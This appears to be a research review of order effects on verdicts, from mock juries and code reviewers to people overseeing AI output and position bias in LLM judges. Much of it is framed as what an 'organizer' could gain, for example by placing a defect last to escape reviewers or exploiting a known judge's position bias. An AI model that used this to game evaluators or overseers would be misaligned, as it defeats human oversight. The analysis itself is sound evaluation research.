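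The experiment is stronger evidence that order affects verdicts than that stories explain the effect. Testimony that flows well might just sound more believable. The 1992 memory results rule out forgetting as an explanation, but not this possibility. An organizer can use the effect in a similar case without knowing the mechanism, but will find it hard to predict which other cases will show the effect.

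The material suited the theory. The prosecution's 50 sentences made up the murder story that Pennington and Hastie had identified in their interviews, and the defense's 50 made up the self-defense story, so each side had a complete story that the right order could make clear. A dispute over forty invoices may contain no such story.

People also build stories when deciding cases other than murder. Hastie asked 20 students to think aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological narrative, three organized their thinking by the legal requirements, none relied mainly on a list of arguments for and against, and two fitted no category.

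### Students, short summaries and real trials

The mock jurors heard a hundred taped sentences, a small fraction of what jurors hear in a real trial. Story order could be more useful in a real trial, because days of jumbled testimony are harder to put in sequence. But trial lawyers have other ways to supply the story, such as the timeline that prosecutor Marcia Clark used in her closing argument in the Simpson case.

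Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports an unpublished experiment on opening statements. When the opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, 75 percent of mock jurors convicted, compared with 40 percent when it previewed the defense's. The statistic he gives is exactly what two groups of 20 would produce, so the study was probably small. An opening statement also adds words, so the experiment tests advocacy more than arrangement. Still, the result suggests that a lawyer can give jurors a story even if the witnesses then testify out of sequence.

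Hastie and Pennington acknowledge that they worked mainly with criminal cases and avoided extremely violent or politically charged ones. The Johnson case was also fairly close, and order would affect the verdict less if the evidence pointed overwhelmingly one way. In their review *Jury Decision Making*, Bornstein and Greene (2011) argue that juries generally weigh evidence well. That can be true even if order has a large effect in close cases.

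Jurors also differ in how they reason. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) describes a range from people who draw selectively on the evidence to build a single story, acknowledging nothing that conflicts with it, to people who build several accounts and test them against the evidence. Those who settled on a single story tended to choose more extreme verdicts and to be very certain of them. They are presumably also the easiest to influence through story order.

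It is unclear whether professional judges would be harder to influence. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges responding to two of their cases. Like jurors, the judges built narratives, but they looked for legally decisive facts from the start, spent more time on credibility and compared the case with earlier ones they knew. Hastie and Pennington infer that a well-formed narrative can sway judges as it sways jurors, but four judges are too few to establish that.

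Advice to lawyers based on this research remains largely untested. Hastie and Pennington write that the side whose evidence more closely follows a narrative order will have an advantage, but in 2008 Hastie called his own suggestions for using the model at trial an "untested conjecture".

### Whether deliberation removes the effect

The experiments described so far measured individual verdicts, but real jurors discuss the case before they decide. Discussion often confirms the view most jurors held at the start. *Jury Decision Making*, a review by Devine, Clayton, Dunford and colleagues (2001), reports that the majority on the first ballot got its verdict more than 90 percent of the time. Discussion could still undo the effect of order if jurors pooled what they had noticed and reconstructed the events together.

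If that pattern held here, deliberation would enlarge the effect. Suppose 12 jurors vote independently, each with a 78 percent chance of voting guilty, as in the arrangement most favorable to the prosecution. At least seven would vote guilty on the first ballot in about 97 percent of juries. If each had a 31 percent chance, as in the least favorable arrangement, at least seven would vote guilty in about 5 percent of juries. If the first majority always prevailed, a 47-point difference between individual jurors would become a difference of more than 90 points between juries.

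The only jury-level test of story order gave a much less clear result. In *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, Reardon (2008) showed students and community members a videotaped trial and had them deliberate for about thirty minutes. Some groups used an evidence-driven style, going through the evidence before taking sides. Others used a verdict-driven style, organizing the discussion around the possible verdicts. Before and after deliberating, participants judged the defendant's guilt and wrote an account of what had happened.

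Students' pro-prosecution stories in verdict-driven groups were more consistent when the prosecution's case came in story order, as the story model predicts. In evidence-driven groups, students' pro-prosecution stories were more consistent when the defense's case came in story order. Community members showed the opposite pattern in both styles. The effect of evidence order on judgments of guilt also depended on the combination of deliberation style and type of participant.

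Some of this pattern may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why discussing the evidence first should reverse the effect for students and restore it for community members. If the pattern is real, an organizer would have to know who the jurors were and how they would deliberate before choosing an order. Either way, the study gives little support to the simple rule that the side whose evidence is in story order gains. Nor does it show that deliberation removes the influence of order, because order still made a difference in combination with the other two factors.

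### Replications, and the missing test on AI judges

Most of the evidence for a predictable story-order effect in humans comes from Pennington and Hastie's own experiments. Their 1992 experiment supports the 1988 result with a different comparison. Reardon's independent study added deliberation and found a more complicated pattern. A large replication of the original four conditions, with several cases and no deliberation, would show how much the 47-point gap depends on the Johnson trial and on the sample of 130 students.

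Nobody appears to have repeated the four-cell design with AI judges in published work. The closest study, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), introduces a set of controversial criminal cases in which language models play jurors, and reports that the simulated jurors' early impressions tended to stick. However, it studies emotionally persuasive statements by defendants, and it merges the background and evidence from the opening statements and the prosecution's case into a single stage. It therefore doesn't test whether an AI judge would convict more often if the prosecution's evidence came in story order and the defense's went witness by witness.

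Human results are a poor guide to how story order affects AI judges. An AI judge with the whole file may easily reconstruct the chronology, which would remove the advantage that story order gave the students. But access to all the evidence may not be enough, since Pennington and Hastie's participants reached different verdicts even when they remembered the evidence equally well. A fair test would need a new case, because a model's training data may include accounts of the Johnson experiment. It would also need repeated runs of each arrangement to separate the effect of order from random variation between runs.

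## Experiments on who is heard first and last

Both sides in a trial can present their evidence in story order, but only one can speak last. Legal systems differ on which side that is. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defense responds, and the prosecution then replies. English rules let the defendant make final representations before the verdict. In Germany the defendant also speaks last, and if the prosecution responds to the defense lawyer's closing argument, the defense lawyer may speak again.

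*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) points out that the German rule rests on an intuition that the last speaker has the most influence on the court. If that is right, the US rule favors the government, but the last word may matter little if first impressions count for more. Experiments have supported both views.

### Why the results conflict

D. C. Pennington designed his 1982 experiment to test a claim that recency effects pervade criminal trials. He thought that earlier studies had simulated trials poorly, so he kept the structure of a trial and changed only the order of the witnesses and of their testimony. He found a primacy effect, with the most convictions when the strongest evidence of guilt came first. According to Qiao and Lagnado, Costabile and Klein (2005) moved only one piece of incriminating evidence, and mock jurors convicted more often when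 it came from the last witness than when it came from the first.

Based on Pennington's result alone, a prosecutor would open with the best witness, but based on Costabile and Klein's, the prosecutor would save the best item for the end. Both results could be correct, because a strong opening witness may influence how people interpret everything that follows, while a single decisive item may have the most effect when nothing comes after it. Neither experiment swapped the order of the two sides, so neither shows which side should go last.

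Experiments that did swap the order of the two sides also disagree. According to the review by Engel and colleagues, Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side went first and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or from strong to weak, and found recency in three of the four combinations. Stone (1969) found clear primacy, but his mock jurors heard a forceful closing speech from the prosecution whichever side presented first. The defense therefore never had the last word, which may be why going second didn't help it.

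Other experiments changed what the parties said as well as when they said it. Insko (1962) used statements that either addressed the other side's evidence or ignored it. He found recency when the second statement addressed the opposing evidence and the first did not. When he told participants at the outset that the case was in dispute, he found primacy if the statement that addressed the opposing evidence came first. In both results, the side that had answered its opponent had the advantage, so the content of the statements may explain much of the apparent effect of order.

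Jurors also differ in which order influences them more. Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence and had one side explain it either beforehand or afterward. People who enjoy effortful thinking were influenced more by an explanation that came before the evidence, and the rest by one that came after. The two tendencies could cancel out when averaged over a mixed jury, but a lawyer who knew the jurors could still use them.

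*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) used a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, and reports more guilty verdicts when the last piece was strong. If the weak pieces still pointed toward guilt, this result fits the "averaging" version of the belief-adjustment model but not the "adding" version.

### A theft case in three orders

Engel and colleagues tested the effect of the order in which the two sides were presented, keeping the evidence the same. Their 221 participants, with an average age of 22, read about Hans H., whose employer accused him of taking €5,200 from the company safe. Only eight people could open the safe, and a technician was at least 99 percent certain that he had seen Hans hurry out of the accounts office at about 19:15. But a manager had met Hans, who was wearing different clothes, at a school across town at 20:00, and the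 drive there takes 45 to 50 minutes.

Participants read each item once, on a screen, and could not go back. One group read all the incriminating items before the exonerating ones. The other group read the two kinds mixed together. Halfway through, the researchers asked roughly half of the participants which way they were leaning. At the end, everyone gave a verdict and estimated the probability that Hans had taken the money. The researchers had instructed them to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt.

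Participants gave lower estimates of guilt when the defense came last, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.01). The result for verdicts was weaker. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, a commentary on the study's 2020 published version, reports conviction rates of 32 percent with the defense last and 40 percent with mixed evidence. If order had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in five (p = 0.21). The comparison was also a weak test of order, because the last item to favor either side favored Hans in both orders.

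The researchers argue that order affected these verdicts indirectly, since it changed the estimates of guilt and those estimates predicted the verdicts. But they also hold that people revise their view of the facts to fit the conclusion they are reaching. If so, the estimates may partly result from the verdicts, which weakens the argument for an indirect effect.

Their second study was larger, with 332 people, and added a third order in which the exonerating evidence came first and the prosecution had the last word. Their statistical models imply these conviction rates:

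| | Defense last | Mixed evidence | Prosecution last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked for a leaning halfway** | 33% | 45% | 58% |
| **Not asked** | 28% | 41% | 55% |

Conviction rates in the two extreme orders differ by about 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points, and a difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0002). The differences between the mixed order and each of the others are less certain. Because the effect favors the side that goes last, whoever sets the order could exploit it. With this case and these readers, a prosecutor who always went last would win about 25 more convictions per hundred trials than one who always went first.

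Among participants who had read only incriminating evidence, 61 percent leaned toward conviction, compared with 12 percent of those who had read only exonerating evidence. After reading all the evidence, the first group convicted less often than the second, by 33 percent to 58 percent. Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the bias of having heard only one side, and that courts need not worry much about judges who form a provisional view.

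Participants overcorrected, as the belief-adjustment model predicts. If they had corrected exactly, all three orders would have produced the same conviction rate. Even so, among people who had read the evidence in the same order, those who leaned toward guilt halfway gave final estimates about 24 points higher than those who did not. The leaning may not have caused this difference, since someone who finds the early evidence convincing is likely to find the whole case convincing. Asking for a leaning had no reliable effect on the verdict.

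The studies also tested whether people change their view of individual pieces of evidence to match their verdict, as coherence models predict. Before reading the case, participants rated similar evidence in unrelated stories. In one, a witness was 99 percent sure that a man had left flowers on a colleague's desk, and participants rated how strongly this suggested that he had. After choosing a verdict, they rated the evidence against Hans. Their ratings had shifted toward their verdict by an average of 0.42 points on an eleven-point scale in the first study and 0.57 in the second.

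The shift supports coherence models, but it was about the same size in every order, so it does not explain why going last helped. Participants gave the second set of ratings after announcing a verdict, so some may just have been justifying it.

The advice in the paper's title depends on a value judgment as well as on the data. By the researchers' calculation, the evidence made Hans's guilt more than 99.9 percent probable, so the order that most often led to his acquittal also led to the most mistakes. They favor giving the defendant the last word because they regard a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal. They acknowledge that the effect could be weaker in a real trial. Their experiments changed the order of the evidence itself, whereas the US and German rules govern closing arguments, which come after the court has heard all the evidence.

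### How the judge has to answer

Some of Engel's participants gave one interim judgment and the rest gave none. Qiao and Lagnado asked theirs for more, to see whether the effect of order depends on how people give their verdict. Their case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose conviction for murdering her two sons was overturned in 2003. The case they used had four pieces of evidence for each side. In the first study, 81 people read one piece at a time and judged after each, while another 78 read each side's evidence as a set and judged after each set.

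Those who judged step by step gave a mean probability of guilt of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defense did. Their verdicts differed in the same direction. Among those who judged whole sets, order had no reliable effect on either measure.

In the second study, participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a set. Among the 93 people in the analysis, the mean probability of guilt was 0.61 with the prosecution last and 0.55 with the defense last, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that evidence presented last gets extra weight only if people judge it piece by piece.

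The second study alone is weak support for this. Its difference of five percentage points has a margin of error of about ten, so the true effect could be as large as 15 points, close to the 19 points in the first study. The first study is better evidence because it compared the two methods directly and found that the effect of order depended on which one people used.

However, it varied two things together, because people who judged step by step both gave more judgments and read the evidence in single pieces. Engel's second study helps to separate these. Its participants also read one item at a time, but the group not asked for a leaning gave no judgment until the end. That group's conviction rate still rose from 28 percent when the defense went last to 55 percent when the prosecution went last. Repeated judgments are therefore not necessary for a recency effect. Reading items one at a time,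 with no way to look back, may be enough, although the two experiments used different cases and participants.

Background information may also affect whether order matters. In an experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson (1998), which Engel and colleagues review, people who judged after every item showed recency with or without background information about the case. People who judged only at the end showed it only if they had received that information.

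Discussing a case partway through may affect jurors the way frequent judgments do. JD Supra, a legal publisher, describes research by Kerr and Jung (2018) in which jurors talked about the evidence before the trial was over. What they heard after the discussion influenced the verdict more than what they had heard before it. Engel's single private question may have changed so little because it is a weaker intervention than a conversation with other jurors.

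How an organizer releases the evidence can therefore matter as much as its order. Someone whose best evidence comes last would want the judge to read the file one item at a time and score each item, a procedure that looks careful and neutral. An overseer who wants to limit recency would do better to ask for each side's material as a whole, though the verdict may still be inaccurate. In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, people who read the prosecution's set and then the defense's put the probability of guilt at 0.50 on average, while Bayes' rule, applied to their own ratings of the evidence, gave 0.63.

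### Auditors, tax advisers and code reviewers

Most of the participants in these experiments had no training in weighing evidence, but auditors do it professionally, often using documents supplied by the company they are auditing. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* reports four experiments with a total of 251 experienced auditors, using realistic audit scenarios. In the first two, all the evidence pointed the same way and its order made no difference. The third used two conflicting items, and order mattered when the auditors judged after each item but not when they judged once at the end. The fourth used four conflicting items, and order mattered under both methods.

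Experience therefore did not protect the auditors from order effects, and waiting until the end to judge helped only when there was very little to read. This fits Engel's results better than Qiao and Lagnado's, whose participants had eight pieces of evidence and showed no reliable order effect when they judged whole sets. Training does not seem to remove the effect either. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, recency persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task and assess each piece of evidence.

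Tax advisers also have a reason to favor one answer, because their client usually prefers it. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990), in *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, asked tax professionals about ambiguous tax treatments and varied both the order of the information and the client's preference. Order changed how reasonable they thought a treatment was and whether they recommended it, but the client's preference changed neither. If this holds more widely, professionals may be better at resisting open pressure than at noticing the influence of order, since nobody has asked them to resist it.

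Reviewing code is much closer to overseeing AI, because reviewers check someone else's work for faults and can block it. Their tools normally list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change spread over five files. The researchers put one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the reviewers.

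One defect was a condition that failed to cover a borderline case. When its file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 percent) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when its file came last. The other defect was a missing command in a list of options. It was found by 52 percent of reviewers when its file came first and 43 percent when its file came last, a gap that could be due to chance. Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Afterward, more than 70 percent said position had not affected whether they found the defects.

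This primacy effect differs from Pennington's. The reviewers gave the later files less attention, but they had probably not formed a first impression that colored how they judged those files. An organizer who wanted to hide a fault would put it last, where Engel's results suggest an advocate should put the strongest evidence. These findings are compatible because Engel's participants had to go through a short series of items, while a code reviewer can skim.

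Records of real projects are consistent with these results but hard to interpret. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 proposed code changes and found that 56.7 percent of the files listed first were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth. But the files were listed alphabetically, so their order was not random, because file names often reflect what a file does. Also, only changes with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, and bug fixes were more common in changes of that size anyway.

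Like AI overseers, these professionals are responsible for the result and review material that someone else has put together. But the researchers chose the orders in these experiments, so nobody has shown that an auditor's client or a programmer could find the best order in advance. A person who approves an AI agent's actions may also handle hundreds of short requests a day, while an auditor studies one company at length. Working quickly could make the overseer more likely to skim, as the code reviewers apparently did. A request with only two or three relevant facts can't be rearranged much, though.

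### People who check AI output

A few experiments have tested how order affects people reviewing the output of AI systems. Most varied the order of cases the system got right and cases it got wrong. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, asked people to use an AI video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. Participants who began with rules the tool handled well came to rely on it too much and made significantly more errors than those who began with rules it handled poorly. The second group underestimated what the tool could do.

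An organizer could exploit this by placing a system's best work at the start of a review. But a larger and more controlled pair of experiments found almost no such effect. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 359 people saw 40 blurred photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn a box to mark a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The box was right in 60 percent of the photographs for everyone, but the errors came mostly early for some participants, mostly late for others and evenly throughout for the rest.

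The participants' own boxes covered about 76 percent of the face on average, whichever order they saw. The clearest effect of order was small and appeared only when the system drew a wrong box on a difficult photograph. In those cases, the participants' final box overlapped with the system's by 19 percent when the errors had come early and 24 percent in the other two orders. Early mistakes therefore made people slightly more willing to depart from the system later. Their ratings of the system's accuracy and trustworthiness did not depend on order.

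In a second experiment, 354 people completed one session with a good, middling or poor system, were told that it had been updated, and then all completed the same second session. The system's quality in the first session had almost no effect on their work in the second. Participants may have judged the system afresh because they believed it had changed. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people carried part of their opinion of an AI system's accuracy from one kind of task to the next.

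The different tasks may explain why Nourani and colleagues found much stronger order effects than Pesenti and colleagues did. The kitchen inspectors in the Nourani study chose which videos to look at and could not correct the tool, whereas the participants with the photographs had to respond to every box. If so, requiring an overseer to check each item would limit the benefit of putting good work first. No experiment has yet varied that requirement alone.

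An overseer's verdict on one proposed action depends more directly on the order of evidence within a single case. The nearest test is a shopping experiment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary and a set of customer reviews for each of four products, with either the summary or the reviews first. Participants rated each product after every stage. The summary moved their opinion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and by about 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had a similar influence in either position.

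An arbitrator who reads the software's summary before the parties' documents is in a similar position to the shoppers who saw the AI summary first. But the figures measure how far opinions moved immediately after each source, so they don't show how much the order changed final opinions. When the summary and the reviews agreed, a summary read second may have had less effect simply because shoppers had already read the same points in the reviews. When they conflicted, opinions moved further toward the reviews than toward the summary.

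## Swap tests of AI judges that compare two answers

Researchers can give a language model the same case in two different orders, using separate requests so that it has no memory of the first when it answers the second. This lets them directly measure the flip rate, which is how often changing the order changes the verdict. Experiments on people usually compare groups instead, because a juror can't hear the same trial afresh in a different order, and this leaves open whose verdicts would have changed. Most measurements of flip rates in language models have used judges that read two answers to a question and say which is better.

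### How a swap test works

The researcher gives the judge a question followed by answer A and answer B, and records which answer wins. In a separate request, the judge gets the same material with B ahead of A. Each pair of verdicts then falls into one of these groups:

| Winner with A listed first | Winner with B listed first | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Stable |
| B | B | Stable |
| A | B | First-favoring |
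| B | A | Second-favoring |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie |
| Tie in one order, A or B in the other | | Partial tie |

If the first-favoring share is *f* and the second-favoring share is *s*, then without ties the judge's net lean is (*f* − *s*)/2, the amount by which the first-listed answer's share of wins exceeds one half. As in the example of the 100 disputes, this is how much an organizer gains by always going first instead of tossing a coin for the order. A negative lean means the judge favors the second-listed answer.

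If a judge picks the first-listed answer in 60 of 100 pairs, it may be biased toward that position, or the better answer may have come first more often. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing both orders is necessary and sufficient to separate these explanations.

### The judges of 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* made the test hard by using pairs of very similar answers, which GPT-3.5 produced by answering each of 80 questions twice. Three judges compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65 percent of pairs, chose the first-listed answer both times in 30 percent, and chose the second-listed answer both times in 5 percent. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46 percent and chose the first-listed answer both times in 50 percent. Claude-v1 was consistent in 24 percent and chose the first-listed answer both times in 75 percent.

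Some of this bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The standard prompt called the two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When the researchers renamed them, Claude-v1 favored the first-listed answer in 11 percent of comparisons, down from 75 percent, and the second-listed answer in 29 percent, up from zero. GPT-4's results barely changed. The bias also varied by subject. The first-listed answer won in both orders in 60 percent of the humanities comparisons but only 4 percent of the math comparisons, where the second-listed answer won in both orders 10 percent of the time.

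The paper suggests two possible causes, the training data and these models' left-to-right processing of text, but tests neither. A general preference for whatever comes first would not explain the later results.

### Stronger judges, tested in spring 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on three sets of comparisons. For 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, they report that the size of the net lean was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B.

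Norman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and frontier models lean less, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The ten judges in their newest group averaged 3.6 points and the eleven older ones averaged 6.2. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, the older group's average drops to 4.0. GPT-5.4 also leaned more than the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, at 1.3 points.

These figures omit the direction of the lean, which an organizer would need, and give only a lower limit for the flip rate. Ties aside, a lean of 12.5 points requires *f* and *s* to differ by 25 points, so Gemini 2.5 Flash must have flipped on at least a quarter of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 could have flipped rarely, or often but about equally in both directions. Either way, always listing one's own answer in the position it favored would have gained less than half a point over random order.

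Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also among the most repeatable judges, with test-retest reliability above 0.95 out of 1. High repeatability does not show that a judge is unaffected by the order of the answers, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence on the most capable judges comes from tests of models released in February and March of that year, and those tests used chatbot answers.

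### Four judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, a study from November 2026, reports the direction of position bias as well as the flip rate. Four open models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Because judges tend to prefer longer text, the researchers kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. This cut the share of decided comparisons won by the longer summary from 74 to 57 percent.

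The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner. The researchers ran everything twice, once with the article above the two summaries and once with it below them. These are the results in percent, rounded:

| Judge | Place of the article | First summary wins twice | Second summary wins twice | Flip rate | Advantage of first place |
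|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | above | 52 | 1 | 53 | +51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below | 7 | 26 | 33 | −18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | above | 11 | 17 | 28 | −7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | below | 10 | 36 | 46 | −26 |
| GPT-5-mini | above | 15 | 12 | 27 | +4 |
| GPT-5-mini | below | 8 | 40 | 49 | −32 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | above | 19 | 6 | 25 | +13 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | below | 11 | 12 | 24 | −1 |

The last column is *f* − *s*, the number of extra wins per hundred that a summary gets from being listed first instead of second. It varies far more than the flip rate. With the article above, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a summary 51 more wins per hundred when it was listed first. With the article below, GPT-OSS-120b still reversed about a quarter of its verdicts, but neither position gave a summary a real advantage.

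Much of GPT-OSS-120b's instability may be noise. When the researchers repeated identical requests for 50 of the articles, with the article placed below, it changed about 15 percent of its verdicts. GPT-5-mini changed 13 percent, DeepSeek-V3.1 4 percent and GPT-4o-mini 2 percent, so noise cannot account for most of the flips by these three.

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Moving the article from top to bottom turned DeepSeek-V3.1's strong preference for the first summary into a preference for the second. Someone who cannot choose the order of the two answers might therefore still influence the verdict by choosing where to put the source document.

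### What an "Equal" option changed

When a judge cannot tell two summaries apart but is forced to choose one, it may choose based on their order. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons with "Equal" as a third answer. Full reversals became less common in seven of the eight settings, but the share of pairs whose verdict changed at all between the two orders, counting partial ties, rose in six.

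Under forced choice, GPT-5-mini with the article above reversed 27 percent of its verdicts. When it could also answer Equal, it reversed only 13 percent, but in another 26 percent it answered Equal in one order and named a winner in the other, so the total that changed with the order rose to 39 percent. Whether this helps an organizer depends on what happens after a tie. If a tie leaves an existing decision in place, the side that benefits from that decision gains as much from a tie as from a win.

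The Equal option also affected judges that almost never used it. With the article above, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered Equal in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its flip rate rose from 53 to 70 percent. With the article below, GPT-4o-mini answered Equal in about one verdict in 200, but the first-listed summary's share of its verdicts rose from 37 to almost 60 percent, which reversed its preference and therefore the order that an organizer should choose.

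Letting the judges answer "equal" worked better when they first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the two on four separate criteria. Swapping the order of the summaries then led to 44 to 65 percent fewer verdict changes of any kind than when judges used the same criteria without the analysis or the "equal" option. But the judges called more than half of the comparisons equal in both orders, and they chose the same summary both times in only 9 to 29 percent.

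### Three judges that favored the second answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested judges on summaries of news articles, this time from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each read the article, then the two summaries, and replied with a single letter to choose the first, choose the second or declare a tie. The researchers counted the pairs in which the verdict changed when the summaries were swapped.

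They also estimated the strength of each judge's bias with a model that works much like Bayes' rule in odds form. An answer has certain odds of winning on its merits, and its place multiplies those odds by a fixed factor:

| Judge | First summary wins twice | Second summary wins twice | Other changes | Factor for second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | about 110 |
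| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | about 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | about 1.2 |

All three judges favored the second summary, but to very different degrees. Ties aside, the model implies that, given two equally good summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would pick the second 55 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 99 percent. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is compatible with no bias. The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. If all three judges saw those pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on about nine in ten.

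Every judge here read the article first, so the favored summary was the one farther from it. The preference for the summary next to the article therefore does not always hold. GPT-4o-mini was the only exception to this preference in the November study, and both studies found that it favored the second summary when the article came first.

### What an organizer would have to know

Placing an answer first would have helped it with the judges of 2023 but not with many later ones. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found a small preference for the second answer in a DeepSeek and a Qwen judge, and a strong preference for the first in a judge from the Nemotron family. An organizer who does not know which model will judge therefore has no good reason to choose either position.

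Knowing which model is the judge may not be enough to predict which position it will favor. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first-listed answer on 21 of 29 questions, whereas in *BayesJudge* it favored the second. The 29 questions are a small sample, and the result counts how often the first answer won, not how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. But the November study produced the same change of direction with one added option. Likewise, in the MT-Bench study, GPT-3.5 went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second when the prompt included three sample judgments.

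The strength of the bias can vary as much as its direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net lean of 4 points in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but about 40 points in *BayesJudge*, if *BayesJudge* tested it on 1,000 pairs. The material and the prompts both differed, so the cause is unclear.

An organizer therefore needs experience with the same model, prompt and kind of material. A few trials are enough if the bias is strong. In 20 trial pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 would typically favor the first summary in about ten and the second in none when the article is placed above the summaries. For GPT-5-mini in the same layout, it would take nearly 800 pairs to distinguish the 4-point advantage from chance, and an advantage that small would be of little use. Whoever runs the judge can collect the same evidence and use it to correct the bias, as methods like *DIAL* (2026) aim to do.

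### Why close comparisons flip most

In *BayesJudge*'s model, listing an answer first multiplies its odds of winning, which could explain why swapping two answers changes only some verdicts. Suppose the multiplier is 3. If an answer's odds on merit are 2 to 1, they become 6 to 1 when it is listed first and 2 to 3 when it is listed second, so swapping the answers usually changes the verdict. If its odds on merit are 10 to 1, they become 30 to 1 in first place and about 3 to 1 in second, so it is the favorite either way. Swapping changes the favorite only when the better answer's odds on merit are smaller than the multiplier.

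In the MT-Bench results, GPT-4 was also more consistent when the two models differed more in quality. It was consistent in 67.5 percent of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which performed about equally well, and in 73.8 percent of those between GPT-3.5 and the weaker Vicuna-13B. When GPT-3.5 faced LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, consistency reached 98.8 percent. An organizer could therefore gain almost nothing by choosing the position of a clearly worse answer.

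The November study found no such pattern. Pairs of summaries whose verdict flipped had an average text similarity of 0.876, against 0.868 for the other pairs, a negligible difference. An organizer therefore cannot pick out the vulnerable pairs by looking for texts that resemble each other. The explanation could still be right, because similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, and the summaries in every pair were already close, covering the same article at the same length with nearly the same content.

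The judge's internal activations are a better guide to whether its verdict will flip when the answers are swapped. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and three small Qwen3 models on 534 pairs of answers. They recorded each model's activations just before its first verdict and trained a simple classifier on them to predict flips. Given one pair that flipped and one that did not, the classifier rated the one that flipped as the more likely to do so 62 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

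A second classifier used outward signs, including the judge's stated confidence, the difference in answer length and the margin between its two verdicts. It scored 78 percent for Qwen3-8B but only 51 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so a narrow margin is not a reliable warning either. The activation method needs access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access could run both orders instead, so its main use would be to avoid the second run.

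### Why accuracy can stay level while verdicts change

Shaik and colleagues found flip rates of 32 to 50 percent on those 534 pairs. Noise did not cause the flips, because when they repeated 100 of the comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. A judge's average accuracy can stay the same even when swapping flips this many verdicts.

A judge can be equally accurate in both orders even when many of its verdicts depend on the order. If one answer in each pair is correct, a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. Suppose a judge flips on 40 of 100 pairs and is right on 39 of the other 60. If it is right on 20 of the flipped pairs in each order, its accuracy is 59 percent both times. These proportions are realistic, since in their first run the four judges were right on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs that did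 not flip and on 47 to 51 percent of those that did, which is about chance.

When researchers list the correct answer first in about half the pairs, a preference for first place helps as often as it hurts. An organizer has no reason to keep that balance. If all 40 flips in the example favor first place, the judge scores 79 percent when the correct answer always comes first and 39 percent when it always comes second.

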